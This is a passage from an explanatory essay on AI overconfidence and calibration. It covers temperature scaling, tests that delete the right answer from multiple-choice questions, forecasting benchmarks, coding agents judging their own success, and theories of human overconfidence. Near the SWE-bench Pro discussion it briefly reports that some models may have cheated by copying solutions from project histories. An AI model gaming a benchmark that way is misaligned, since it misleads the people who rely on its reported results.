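The expected calibration error (ECE) on these pictures would be zero even though the probability of a fox is now more than three times too high, because ECE measures calibration only for the top label. Temperature scaling moves probability between listed labels, so it can't reserve any for unlisted ones.

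Engineers also use temperature scaling when the labels stay the same and the images change. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on photographs altered by 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities. The correct label was always among the options, so in the terms of the omission account, the unmodelled possibility was a cause rather than an outcome. The classifiers had been trained on clean images and had not learned how blur can make one object look like another.

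| Test | ECE without correction: lower quartile, median, upper quartile | ECE with temperature scaling: lower quartile, median, upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 0.057, 0.127, 0.288 | 0.022, 0.049, 0.180 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.057, 0.102, 0.164 | 0.031, 0.072, 0.129 |
| Advertisement clicks | 0.041, 0.097, 0.135 | 0.055, 0.113, 0.149 |

The quartiles summarise results across the altered versions of each test set. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption grew. Temperature scaling still gave better calibration than no correction on photographs, but a temperature chosen on clean images didn't keep the classifiers well calibrated under heavy corruption. On advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration worse. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks generally worked better on images.

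Ovadia and colleagues also ran a test in which the right answer was sometimes missing from the classifiers' options. They trained classifiers on genetic sequences from 10 classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 others. When the best method was at least 90% confident, it was right less than 65% of the time.

### Newer image models

The pattern reported in 2017 and 2019, in which classifiers start out overconfident and get worse as images change, no longer holds everywhere. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older networks with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, that had extensive pretraining on other images. The newer networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error of 0.094, which implies an average confidence of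 roughly 77%.

As corruption increased, the newer networks' ECE fell, partly because their initial underconfidence offset their failure to lower confidence enough. For example, if corruption lowers a network's accuracy from 86% to 70% but its confidence only from 77% to 68%, the network looks better calibrated even though its confidence has fallen too little. Still, confidence rose less relative to accuracy in the newer networks than in the older ones, so initial underconfidence doesn't fully explain the improvement.

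Temperature scaling can worsen calibration on corrupted images when a model is underconfident on clean ones. It corrects the underconfidence by raising the model's confidence, but that underconfidence would have helped offset the overconfidence that corruption causes. At the two highest levels of corruption, EVA's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

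The newer networks' advantage also depended on the subject of the images. Hekler and colleagues adapted ConvNeXt and BEiT to medical images and tested them on corrupted photographs of skin lesions. Calibration error rose along with classification error, as it had in the older studies. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet comes from training, particularly on vast numbers of similar images, rather than from the networks' design. This fits the omission account, since training on more kinds of image leaves fewer kinds that are unfamiliar to the network. But heavy regularization may also have lowered the networks' confidence, and the study didn't separate the two effects.

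Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that pretraining helps in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as new hospital scanners and wildlife cameras in new places. Some models started from random weights. Others started from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data, including the image-processing parts of two models trained on pictures with text. The models that started from foundation models were consistently better calibrated after the change, and a further test indicated that this was due to pretraining rather than size.

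Roschewitz and colleagues also found a simple way to improve the calibration of single models. When they fitted a correction such as temperature scaling, they added unrelated photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images. This improved calibration under changed conditions across all eight tasks, including mammograms. Photographs of textures contain no information about how a new scanner changes a mammogram, so they presumably help by making the correction lower confidence in general. Calibration on familiar images often got worse, as one would expect from a correction that doesn't distinguish them from unfamiliar ones.

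These tests change the images much more than the list of labels. The list is easy to change in vision-language models, which learn to match pictures with text. A user types in some labels, and the model scores how well each one fits the picture. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for a model without task-specific tuning on ten sets of images, using classes that the tuned competitors hadn't trained on. The model was right 74.3% of the time, with an average ECE of 0.044. However, its pretraining may have included many of these classes, and the right label was always among the options.

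With such a model, the camera's owner could add "badger" without retraining. But the standard method still applies softmax to the labels the owner typed, so it leaves no probability for an animal the owner didn't think of.

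## Do language models allow for answers and outcomes nobody has named?

The wildlife camera's classifier has to choose from its three labels, but a language model can write anything, including "none of these". The most direct test of whether a model treats the listed options as the only possible ones is to delete the right answer from a multiple-choice question and see how the model's choice and confidence change.

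### Deleting the right answer

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that their larger models were well calibrated on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but that replacing an option with "none of the above" made them less accurate and less well calibrated. In 2024 Haochun Wang and colleagues found that models would choose one of the offered answers even when all of them were wrong, and suggested that models may pick the least incorrect option.

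Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. When they replaced the right answer with "none of the above", scores typically dropped by 30 to 50%. Strong models' scores also fell, from 90.8% to 65.7% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 90.1% to 60.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When "none of the above" replaced a wrong answer instead, scores stayed close to normal, which suggests that the drop comes from models often failing to choose the phrase when it is correct, rather than from its presence among the options.

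Some of those "mistakes" may be reasonable. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The answer is "a fetus", but if that option is removed, "an embryo" is arguably close enough. Tam and colleagues tried to exclude such questions, but they relied on GPT-4o to do most of the sorting, and it agreed with human judges on only 72.4% of a sample. People also find these questions hard. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was correct. The students with pruned fault trees similarly gave little to "all other problems".

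The drop was about 18% in college mathematics and 66% in business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can solve a mathematics problem and then look for its answer in the list, whereas in business ethics it has to compare the options with each other. If so, a model is better at noticing that the right answer is missing when it has first worked out an answer itself.

Confidence barely changed when the right answer was missing. For GPT-4o-mini, a small model, the probability of the chosen option fell by an average of 3 percentage points.

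Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, repeated the test with questions about videos. They deleted the right answer and then either listed "none of the above" as an option, told the model it could give that reply, or did neither. These are some of their results on one set of videos:

| Model | Correct on the original questions | Chose "none of the above" when listed | Gave that reply when told it could | Noticed unprompted |
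| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 31.0% | 28.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 60.6% | 52.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 74.6% | 21.0% | 23.2% | 1.6% |
| InternVL3 | 79.2% | 9.6% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

InternVL3 had the highest score on the original questions but was the worst of these four at noticing that the answer was missing. (The last column is less damning than it looks. The prompt told the models to reply with the letter of an option, so a model could only point out the problem by disobeying.)

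Wang and colleagues also compared six models' confidence before and after the deletion, and the two distributions largely overlapped. For two versions of Google's Gemma 3, most answers had a confidence near 100% both times. "None of the above" was on the list during this measurement, so these models had a correct option after the deletion, but they usually gave it almost no probability. The camera's classifier, by contrast, gives badgers no probability because it has no label for them.

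The odds that a model chose "none of the above" were 2.7 to 5.5 times higher on questions it had originally answered correctly, but even then it usually failed to do so. Showing the models more frames from each video made them more accurate on the original questions but less likely to detect a missing answer. When told it could reject every option, the larger version of Gemma 3 detected 24.5% of missing answers with 8 frames and 18.4% with 16. Repeating the last frame to make the input longer had little effect, so the decline seems to come from the extra content. More tosses similarly made the coin observer surer of one of two wrong hypotheses.

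Models do better when the prompt asks them to check the options one at a time. On another set of videos, this raised Qwen3-VL's success with "none of the above" on the list from 17.4% to 48.2%, while its accuracy on the original questions fell by about 3 points. Training can also help. Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions where "none of the above" was sometimes right. Its score rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that answer was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong, so part of the gain probably came from choosing "none of the above" more often in general.

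### What naming the catch-all changes

In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested three newer systems called decision models: Jev, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions. A decision model takes a question and a list of choices and gives each choice a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to 100%. Businesses can use one to pick a software tool for a task, for example, or to send doubtful cases to a person.

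One of Munot's experiments is a nearly exact test of the formula from the camera example. He took lists with several correct choices, removed the correct choice that the model had rated highest, and looked at the probability it then gave the next correct one. If a model just rescales the remaining probabilities, the formula gives that choice's new probability. On average, this prediction was within 13 percentage points of the model's actual probability for every model and dataset, and sometimes within 1. On legal questions, Jev gave the second correct choice an average probability of 19% when the first was on the list and 71% when it wasn't, although the facts of the cases were the same.

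Munot then gave the models lists with no correct choice at all, first without "none of the above" and then with it. The ranges below cover the three models:

| What was on the list | Average confidence without "none of the above" | Chose "none of the above" when offered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random software tools | 74–79% | 93–98% |
| Random passages of text | 49–71% | 100% |
| Passages related to the question | 61–67% | 79–88% |
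| Articles of human rights law, none violated | 83–87% | 7–37% |

The random lists show how misleading the confidence figures can be. A model might give an irrelevant tool 75%, but the same model nearly always chooses "none of the above" when that option is available, so it had the information needed to reject the list. Like the camera's 80% for a cat, the 75% only makes sense if one of the listed choices is right.

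GPT-6 Luna Decisions could also refuse to answer, and did so for 46% of the random lists but only about 5% of the others. Its confidence figures cover only the lists it answered. When Munot added "none of the above" to one of the lists it had refused, it answered.

Explicitly offering "none of the above" wasn't enough with the legal lists. The other options on each list were all articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the model had to decide from the facts of a real case which ones the state had violated. An article that a state has plausibly been accused of violating is harder to rule out than an irrelevant software tool. Support theory predicts this difference, because the alternative to a vague "none of the above" is a specific charge that fits many of the facts.

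Sensible guessing may also partly explain the legal result. In 847 of the 1,000 cases in the full dataset, the state had violated at least one article. Because violations are so common, a model could reasonably name an article in a doubtful case, and it would then be wrong about most of the cases with no violation. In those cases, a model that gave 45% to one article and 40% to "none of the above" would also be marked wrong, even though it had given the right answer a substantial probability.

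Still, the videos show the same pattern. On questions about the order or timing of events, the wrong options were closer in meaning to the deleted answer, and most of the openly available models noticed less often that the answer was missing. A named catch-all helps most when the listed options are obviously bad and least when they are plausible, which is also when a person reading the output is most likely to believe it.

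The wording of this option also affects accuracy. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini scored 47.6% when the correct option was "none of the above" and 37.6% when it was "answer not found". A small Llama model scored 32.3% and 13.4% respectively. The two phrases mean roughly the same thing in a multiple-choice test, so this looks like the dependence on descriptions that Tversky and Koehler found in people.

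### Is a missing fact false or unknown?

A model that always allowed for unlisted possibilities would wrongly answer "unknown" even when the list is complete, as an airline's timetable is. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests whether language models can tell when to treat missing information as a "no".

The benchmark has 320 scenarios, each in three versions that differ only in the stated assumption about missing facts. In one scenario, software may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The prompt includes the fact that it has passed its tests but nothing about approval. Under the open-world assumption, the answer to whether it may go live is "unknown". Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is "false". Under the local closed-world assumption, the information is complete for only some kinds of fact, so the answer depends on whether permission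 to go live is one of those kinds.

Six models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta gave the right answer 71% to 99.9% of the time. But a program that always made the same assumption could score 70%, because in many scenarios the answer is the same in all three versions. In the 192 scenarios where the answer changes, the models got all three versions right 18% to 99% of the time.

Belardinelli and colleagues also gave the models two sources, one complete for certain kinds of fact and one partial, which separates the two possible errors:

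| Model | Took a gap in an incomplete source as "false" | Failed to take a gap in a complete source as "false" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.7% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| Mistral Small | 8.5% | 77.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.7% | 71.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 3.5% |

The omission account predicts the first error, but only DeepSeek V4 Flash made it often. The other five models made the opposite error more often. In a version where the models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, five of the six asked for information in 21% to 46% of the cases where they should have denied the request, while Llama 4 Maverick never did.

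while Llama 4 Maverick never did.

These results count against the idea that language models generally treat the information they're given as complete. But the prompts told the models how to treat gaps, so the results show whether models follow such a rule, not what they assume without one. "Unknown" was also one of the three permitted answers, so the task is closer to Munot's lists that included "none of the above". When nobody offers such an answer, models often err in the opposite direction and answer when they should say they don't know. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2025 that even models trained to reason at length fail on unanswerable questions.

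### Forecasting real events

Researchers can't remove the right answer from a question about the future, because nobody knows it yet. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, which takes its questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events. Five models answered 300 yes-or-no questions about events that took place after their training data ended.

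Claude Opus 4.5 was the best calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.120, but its most extreme forecasts were overconfident in both directions. It gave 20 events an average probability of 95%, and 14 of them happened; it gave 36 events an average probability of 5%, and 7 of them happened.

The other four models had ECEs from 0.284 to 0.395, but those figures are probably too high. The prompt asked each model for an answer and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, yet only once gave a probability below 50%. It had apparently reported its confidence in its own answer, so the calculation would have treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". Comparing each model's average confidence in its favoured answer with its accuracy avoids the problem:

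| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 points |

All five models were overconfident, but GPT-5.2 was no longer the worst. This weakens Nel's conclusion that extra reasoning harms calibration, because that conclusion is based largely on GPT-5.2's ECE.

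"Yes" and "no" cover every outcome, so only omitted causes could explain this overconfidence. If they do, giving models more information about possible causes should help, and it does improve their accuracy. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (October 2026) compared models including GPT-6 Astra with the prediction market Polymarket on 54 questions. Every model did worse than the market without search, but the leading models did about as well as the market when they had full access to search.

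Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found, however, that adding news articles made forecasts less accurate in some subjects, because models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events. Those are mistakes about causes that were included in the model's reasoning.

Models can also become better calibrated without learning about more causes. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a small model trained on about 2,100 forecasting questions. Training reduced its expected calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 when it could search for evidence, and from 0.170 to 0.103 in a separate run when it couldn't. Without search, the model couldn't have found overlooked causes in the news. It may instead have learned how often its forecasts go wrong and adjusted its confidence to match.

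Two other tests suggest that missing outcomes aren't the main source of overconfidence in forecasts. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models made similar predictions for 104 football matches but differed sharply in calibration, even though the possible results were the same for all of them. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models predicted whether prices would fall, hold or rise over five days. Those options cover every possible outcome, yet the models had expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 0.209 to 0.361. A specialized model had an ECE of 0.057, but it achieved this by staying close to the historical frequencies, and its forecasts were hardly more accurate than those frequencies alone.

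Most forecasting tests give models no way to allow for an unlisted outcome. The prompt in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) requires probabilities for exactly the listed outcomes and adds, "Do not invent additional outcomes." The *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) prompt instructs the model to consider what would have to be true for its forecast to be wrong. But the probabilities of the listed options must still sum to 1, so a model that comes up with another outcome can only shift probability between the listed ones.

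*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses a format without this restriction. One question is which company the US government will buy a stake of more than 5% in by September 2025. The model names one company and gives the probability that this answer is right. If it gives that company 40%, the other 60% covers every other company, including any the model hasn't considered. The model can still be overconfident in the company it names.

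### Forecasting their own success

Language models can also greatly overestimate their ability to do a task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose unsolved mathematical conjectures and estimated its chance of resolving each one. Its estimates for 87 of them averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes, but it succeeded on only 9.

Overlooked obstacles are a natural explanation for the overconfidence, because nobody can list everything that might block a proof that nobody has found. But the model also chose the problems, and if its judgements of difficulty contain random error, the problems that look most promising will tend to be those whose difficulty it has underestimated, even if it has overlooked no obstacles. Its estimates were still informative, since a problem it solved had received a higher estimate than one it didn't about 71%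 of the time.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, language models that can read and edit software by themselves. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from changes to real software projects. A second agent running on the same model then estimated the chance that the attempt had succeeded. Across all the methods they tried, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

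An attempt either passes the benchmark's tests or doesn't, so again no outcome is missing, but the reviewing agent can miss a bug. Kaddour and colleagues therefore tried a second prompt, in which they told the agent to search for bugs before giving its estimate. This works like unpacking, because the agent considers specific faults instead of the vague possibility that something is wrong.

| Model | Tasks passed | Overconfidence, ordinary review | Overconfidence, searching for bugs | ECE, ordinary review | ECE, searching for bugs |
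| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 39 points | 26 points | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 55 points | 40 points | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 34 points | 20 points | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The new prompt improved calibration for all three models, and the share of failed attempts given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, an agent had to make a book catalogue return an extra piece of information. The ordinary reviewer judged the one-line change correct and gave it an 85% chance of success. The agent searching for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the information out and gave it 25%, and the change did fail. This is a good example of an omitted cause, because anyone can find the bug by reading the code, without knowing how confident the reviewer was.

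The average improvement, though, may have little to do with finding the right bugs. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for successful attempts and 12 points for failed ones, so it became more pessimistic about successes and failures alike. A standard statistical correction, fitted to its ordinary estimates, reduced its ECE to 0.01. The other two models lowered their estimates more for failures (18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude), which is what we would expect if they were finding real bugs, but neither difference was statistically significant. Walters and colleagues' experiments on listing unknowns left a similar doubt about people.

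Agents that watched an attempt in progress also became more pessimistic, but not much better at telling which attempts would succeed. Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, by which point it was too low. Its estimates fell further for attempts that went on to succeed (46 points) than for those that failed (38 points).

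### When the test itself is wrong

In July 2026 OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details that the task never mentioned. An agent that was 90% sure of such a solution would look overconfident even though the solution was correct.

At the extreme, if 30 of the 100 attempts were correct but wrongly marked as failures, the overconfidence in ordinary reviews would shrink from 39 points to 9 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 55 to 25 for Gemini, and from 34 to 4 for Claude. The prompt to search for bugs would then have moved Claude's average estimate from 4 points too high to 10 points too low, which is a larger error.

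The real effect is probably smaller. OpenAI also found tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which makes agents look less overconfident than they are. The best models now pass 80.3% of the public tasks, so they must be passing some of the broken ones, though some may have cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A separate audit, described in the LessWrong post *swe bench pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

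Even the largest correction leaves Gemini overconfident by 25 points, but it could remove nearly all of Claude's overconfidence. Wrong verdicts also make it harder to tell whether searching for bugs helps agents identify failures, because some attempts marked as failed may have been correct, and agents had no reason to lower their estimates on those.

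## What else causes overconfidence?

A coding agent looks overconfident when its correct program fails a broken test, even though it has overlooked nothing. People can also look overconfident without overlooking anything, and several explanations that compete with the omission account start from this fact.

### Random error

Suppose a person makes 1,000 claims. They should be 90% confident in half of them and 70% confident in the other half, and they know which are which. But they record the numbers carelessly, and one in five claims, 100 from each half, gets the other half's number.

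Of the 500 claims the person reports at 90%, 400 merit it, and 360 of those come true. The other 100 merit only 70%, and 70 of those come true. The total is 430 out of 500, or 86%. By the same arithmetic, the claims reported at 70% come true 74% of the time. Mixing up some numbers is enough on its own to make the person overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 70%.

If we sort the same claims by the probability they merit, the reports look underconfident instead. Claims that merit 90% got an average report of only 86%. Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used this reversal to reconcile two bodies of research. Psychologists who grouped judgements by objective probability had generally found people too cautious, while calibration studies, which group them by stated probability, had found people too sure. Adding random error to perfectly calibrated judgements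 can produce both results.

In the example, average confidence and average accuracy are both 80%, so swaps like these can't explain why people are too sure on average. Random error can make people overconfident on average when the scale starts at 50%. Someone who has no idea which of two answers is right, but whose estimate is randomly off by 10 points in either direction, will choose the answer the error favours and report 60% confidence. They will be right only half the time, and the errors can't cancel because nobody can report less than 50%.

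Mistaken certainty is harder to explain by random error. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) cites studies in which people were wrong about 20% of the time when they claimed to be 100% sure. For random error to produce that, two in five of the "certain" answers would have to be pure guesses, or a larger share half-informed ones. People were also willing to bet money on these answers, so their stated certainty wasn't just a recording mistake.

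### Hard and misleading questions

A researcher's choice of questions can create overconfidence. Suppose a person assigns 80% probability to each of 100 claims, and 80 of them are true. If the researcher drops 40 of the true claims for being too easy, only 40 of the remaining 60 are true, or 67%. The person's confidence in those claims is still 80%, so they are overconfident by 13 points.

*Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (Dorst, 2020) opens with three questions: whether Rome or Madrid has more people, whether the printing press or Machiavelli's *The Prince* came first, and whether an American football field is longer than a lap of the bases in baseball. Several dozen people were 64% confident on average and right 44% of the time. That is worse than chance, so what they knew must, on balance, have misled them. Koriat and colleagues' pool also included questions that only 32% of people had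 answered correctly.

In 1993 Peter Juslin argued that people are well calibrated when researchers draw the subjects of their questions at random from a natural environment. Random selection seems to remove some overconfidence, but Walters and colleagues still found about 5 points of it on randomly drawn questions before they gave any prompt.

Dorst goes further and asks when overconfidence is evidence of bad reasoning. Calibration studies measure people's confidence and the share of their claims that are true, but not how confident it would have been rational to be, given what those people knew. Suppose an urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, and someone draws one coin to toss 100 times. Before the first toss, the rational confidence in heads is 60% for every toss, but the coin will land heads either every time or never, so even someone who reasons perfectly will be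 badly miscalibrated.

He thinks a calibration test is still good evidence of whether someone is overconfident if its questions are random and unrelated, and we know nothing about them that the test-taker doesn't. In one of his examples, we are initially 37.5% sure that a man named Calvin is substantially overconfident in 50 claims, each of which he is 80% confident in. If we learn that 70% of the claims were true, we should become 78% sure that he is substantially overconfident.

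This inference can fail if we know that Calvin did badly on the whole test. If half his answers were wrong, the test was probably hard, and we might expect even a perfectly rational person's 80% claims to come true only 70% of the time. Calvin's 70% would then be evidence that he is rational, unless his low overall score is a sign that he reasons badly. Dorst therefore wants researchers to work out how miscalibrated a rational person would be on a particular test, and compare people with that instead of with perfect calibration.

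This is a good objection to quiz studies. It applies less to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, since nobody chooses the inflation rate to trick the economists (though one shock can make many of their forecasts wrong at once, like the single coin from the urn). It also doesn't change the measured gap between confidence and accuracy. A defender of the omission account could reply that sensible people should allow for misleading questions, and that the quiz-takers left this possibility out. But unless we can show that they hadn't thought of it, this reply makes the account true by definition.

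### Too few examples

Suppose someone has to give a range that they are 100% sure contains the population of Burma. They remember the populations of three other Asian countries and give the smallest and the largest. If the four countries are a random selection, Burma is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, the third or the largest. It falls inside the range in two of these four cases, so the "100%" range is right half the time. With $n$ remembered countries, the chance is

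$$\frac{n-1}{n+1},$$

and it takes 19 countries to reach 90%.

In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) propose that people accurately describe the examples they remember but treat them as if they were the whole population. In their simulations, ranges meant to contain the true figure 50% of the time did so only 34% of the time when based on four countries. Small samples tend to understate the population's spread, and their centre usually differs from the population's. When people give ranges that they are 100% sure contain the true figure, the ranges often contain it only about 40% of the time, as we would expect if people relied on two or three examples.

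This resembles the omission account, and Hansson and colleagues write that people consider only the sources of error that their sample represents explicitly. But unlike the omission account, their model predicts that when someone else supplies the range and people only judge how likely it is to be right, their errors nearly cancel over many questions. Someone who remembers four countries, one of them inside the range, will say 25%. That may be far too high or far too low, but forgetting the other countries is about as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it.

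To test this, 20 students produced ranges for the populations of countries, and 20 others judged the probability that the ranges were right. The results supported the prediction that the students who produced ranges would be extremely overconfident and those who judged them much less so. If people neglected everything they hadn't recalled, and this always made them too sure, the judges should have been badly overconfident too. Juslin, Winman and Hansson later developed the model in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007).

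### One-sided search for evidence

Koriat and colleagues suspected that people look for evidence that supports the answer they already prefer. They asked 200 volunteers to choose answers to trivia questions and then, before stating their confidence, to write down a reason for their choice, a reason against it, or one of each. Only the people who wrote reasons against their choice became significantly better calibrated. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, presumably because people were already thinking of one.

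Extra effort can't explain the improvement, since writing both reasons is more work and didn't significantly help. That result is awkward for Koriat and colleagues too, because these people had also written down a contradicting reason. The researchers point out that it was often just a qualification of the supporting one. People evidently find it hard to argue against themselves: 11 of the 66 volunteers who had to contradict their answers wrote mostly supporting reasons anyway. (In a later study by other researchers, lawyers listed reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case, and their calibration didn't improve.)

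Omitted causes produce overconfidence only if they tend to count against the favoured answer. One-sided search explains why they would, so it is partly a theory about omission. But Koriat and colleagues also found that people neglected reasons they had just written down and so can't have overlooked. In another experiment, volunteers listed every reason they could find for and against both answers and rated the strength of each. Their confidence had a correlation of 0.56 with the total strength of the reasons for the answer they chose. For the answer they rejected, the correlation was 0.03.

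### Why guessing pays

Language models learn partly from being graded, which may encourage them to bluff. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

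Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p$, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded this way. The tenth gave partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a flawed answer.

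They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.) A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should say "I don't know".

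The argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't by itself explain why they would report too much confidence. A student who guesses on a multiple-choice exam may know that the guess has a 25% chance of being right, and would say so if asked. Ordinary grading gives models no reason to report their confidence accurately, but also no reason to overstate it.

### What training does to confidence

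A language model first learns to predict a huge collection of text. Training at this stage penalizes it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual text, so rescaling probabilities that are systematically too high or too low would reduce the penalty. Kalai and colleagues argue that this tends to make models calibrated, at least in a weak sense. They reproduce charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions at this stage and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good responses. The earlier paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) likewise notes that developers' later training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration.

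Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested whether a different reward would help. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. They subtracted a Brier penalty, so that a model stating a confidence of $q$ receives $1-(1-q)^2$ if it is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong. If its answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

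$$p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model's expected score is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be right and states that answer's true probability. If that probability is 60%, the expected score is 0.36 for stating 60% and 0.20 for stating 100%.

The researchers trained a small Qwen model on questions whose answers require facts from two paragraphs. They deleted one of the paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets:

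| Reward | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | ECE, unfamiliar questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward had an ECE almost exactly equal to its share of wrong answers, which is what it would get by claiming 100% confidence every time. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the model was already badly overconfident before reinforcement learning, so the reward can't have been the original cause. The results may differ from GPT-4's because GPT-4's charts used the probabilities it gave the options, while Damani and colleagues asked their model to state its confidence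 in words and numbers.

### Certainty as the default

Stated confidence may start out high because models express certainty unless something stops them. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) examined this in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* by giving short stories to Qwen3-4B, another small model. In one story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not in the white one. When asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should say that it *might* be.

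In 300 such stories, the model was wrongly certain 14% of the time when it completed a sentence, 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The rating task may have been harder to interpret because the model had to produce the number without first giving an answer. Each story lists every box, so a missing outcome can't explain the model's false certainty.

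The researchers then looked for features, patterns of activity inside the model that they could turn up or down. Certain answers depended on a broad set of features that were active in both certain and uncertain stories, while uncertain answers depended on a small, separate set. In stories where the model had correctly hedged, suppressing 20 of these uncertainty features cut its success from 99% to zero. Suppressing the top 20 certainty features had no effect on certain answers. Boosting the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences and 30 of 82 answers that should have been "I don't know", but only one of 241 ratings.

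These interventions are good evidence about what makes this model hedge, but they don't explain why the uncertainty features sometimes fail to respond. If they fail because the model doesn't represent the red box as still possible, that would be a kind of omission. Mazzaccara and colleagues studied only one model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and in the stories they boosted the features only where they already knew the answer was wrong. When they boosted the same features on questions about probable and improbable events, without selecting wrong answers, the model became less certain about both.

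### Inevitable errors

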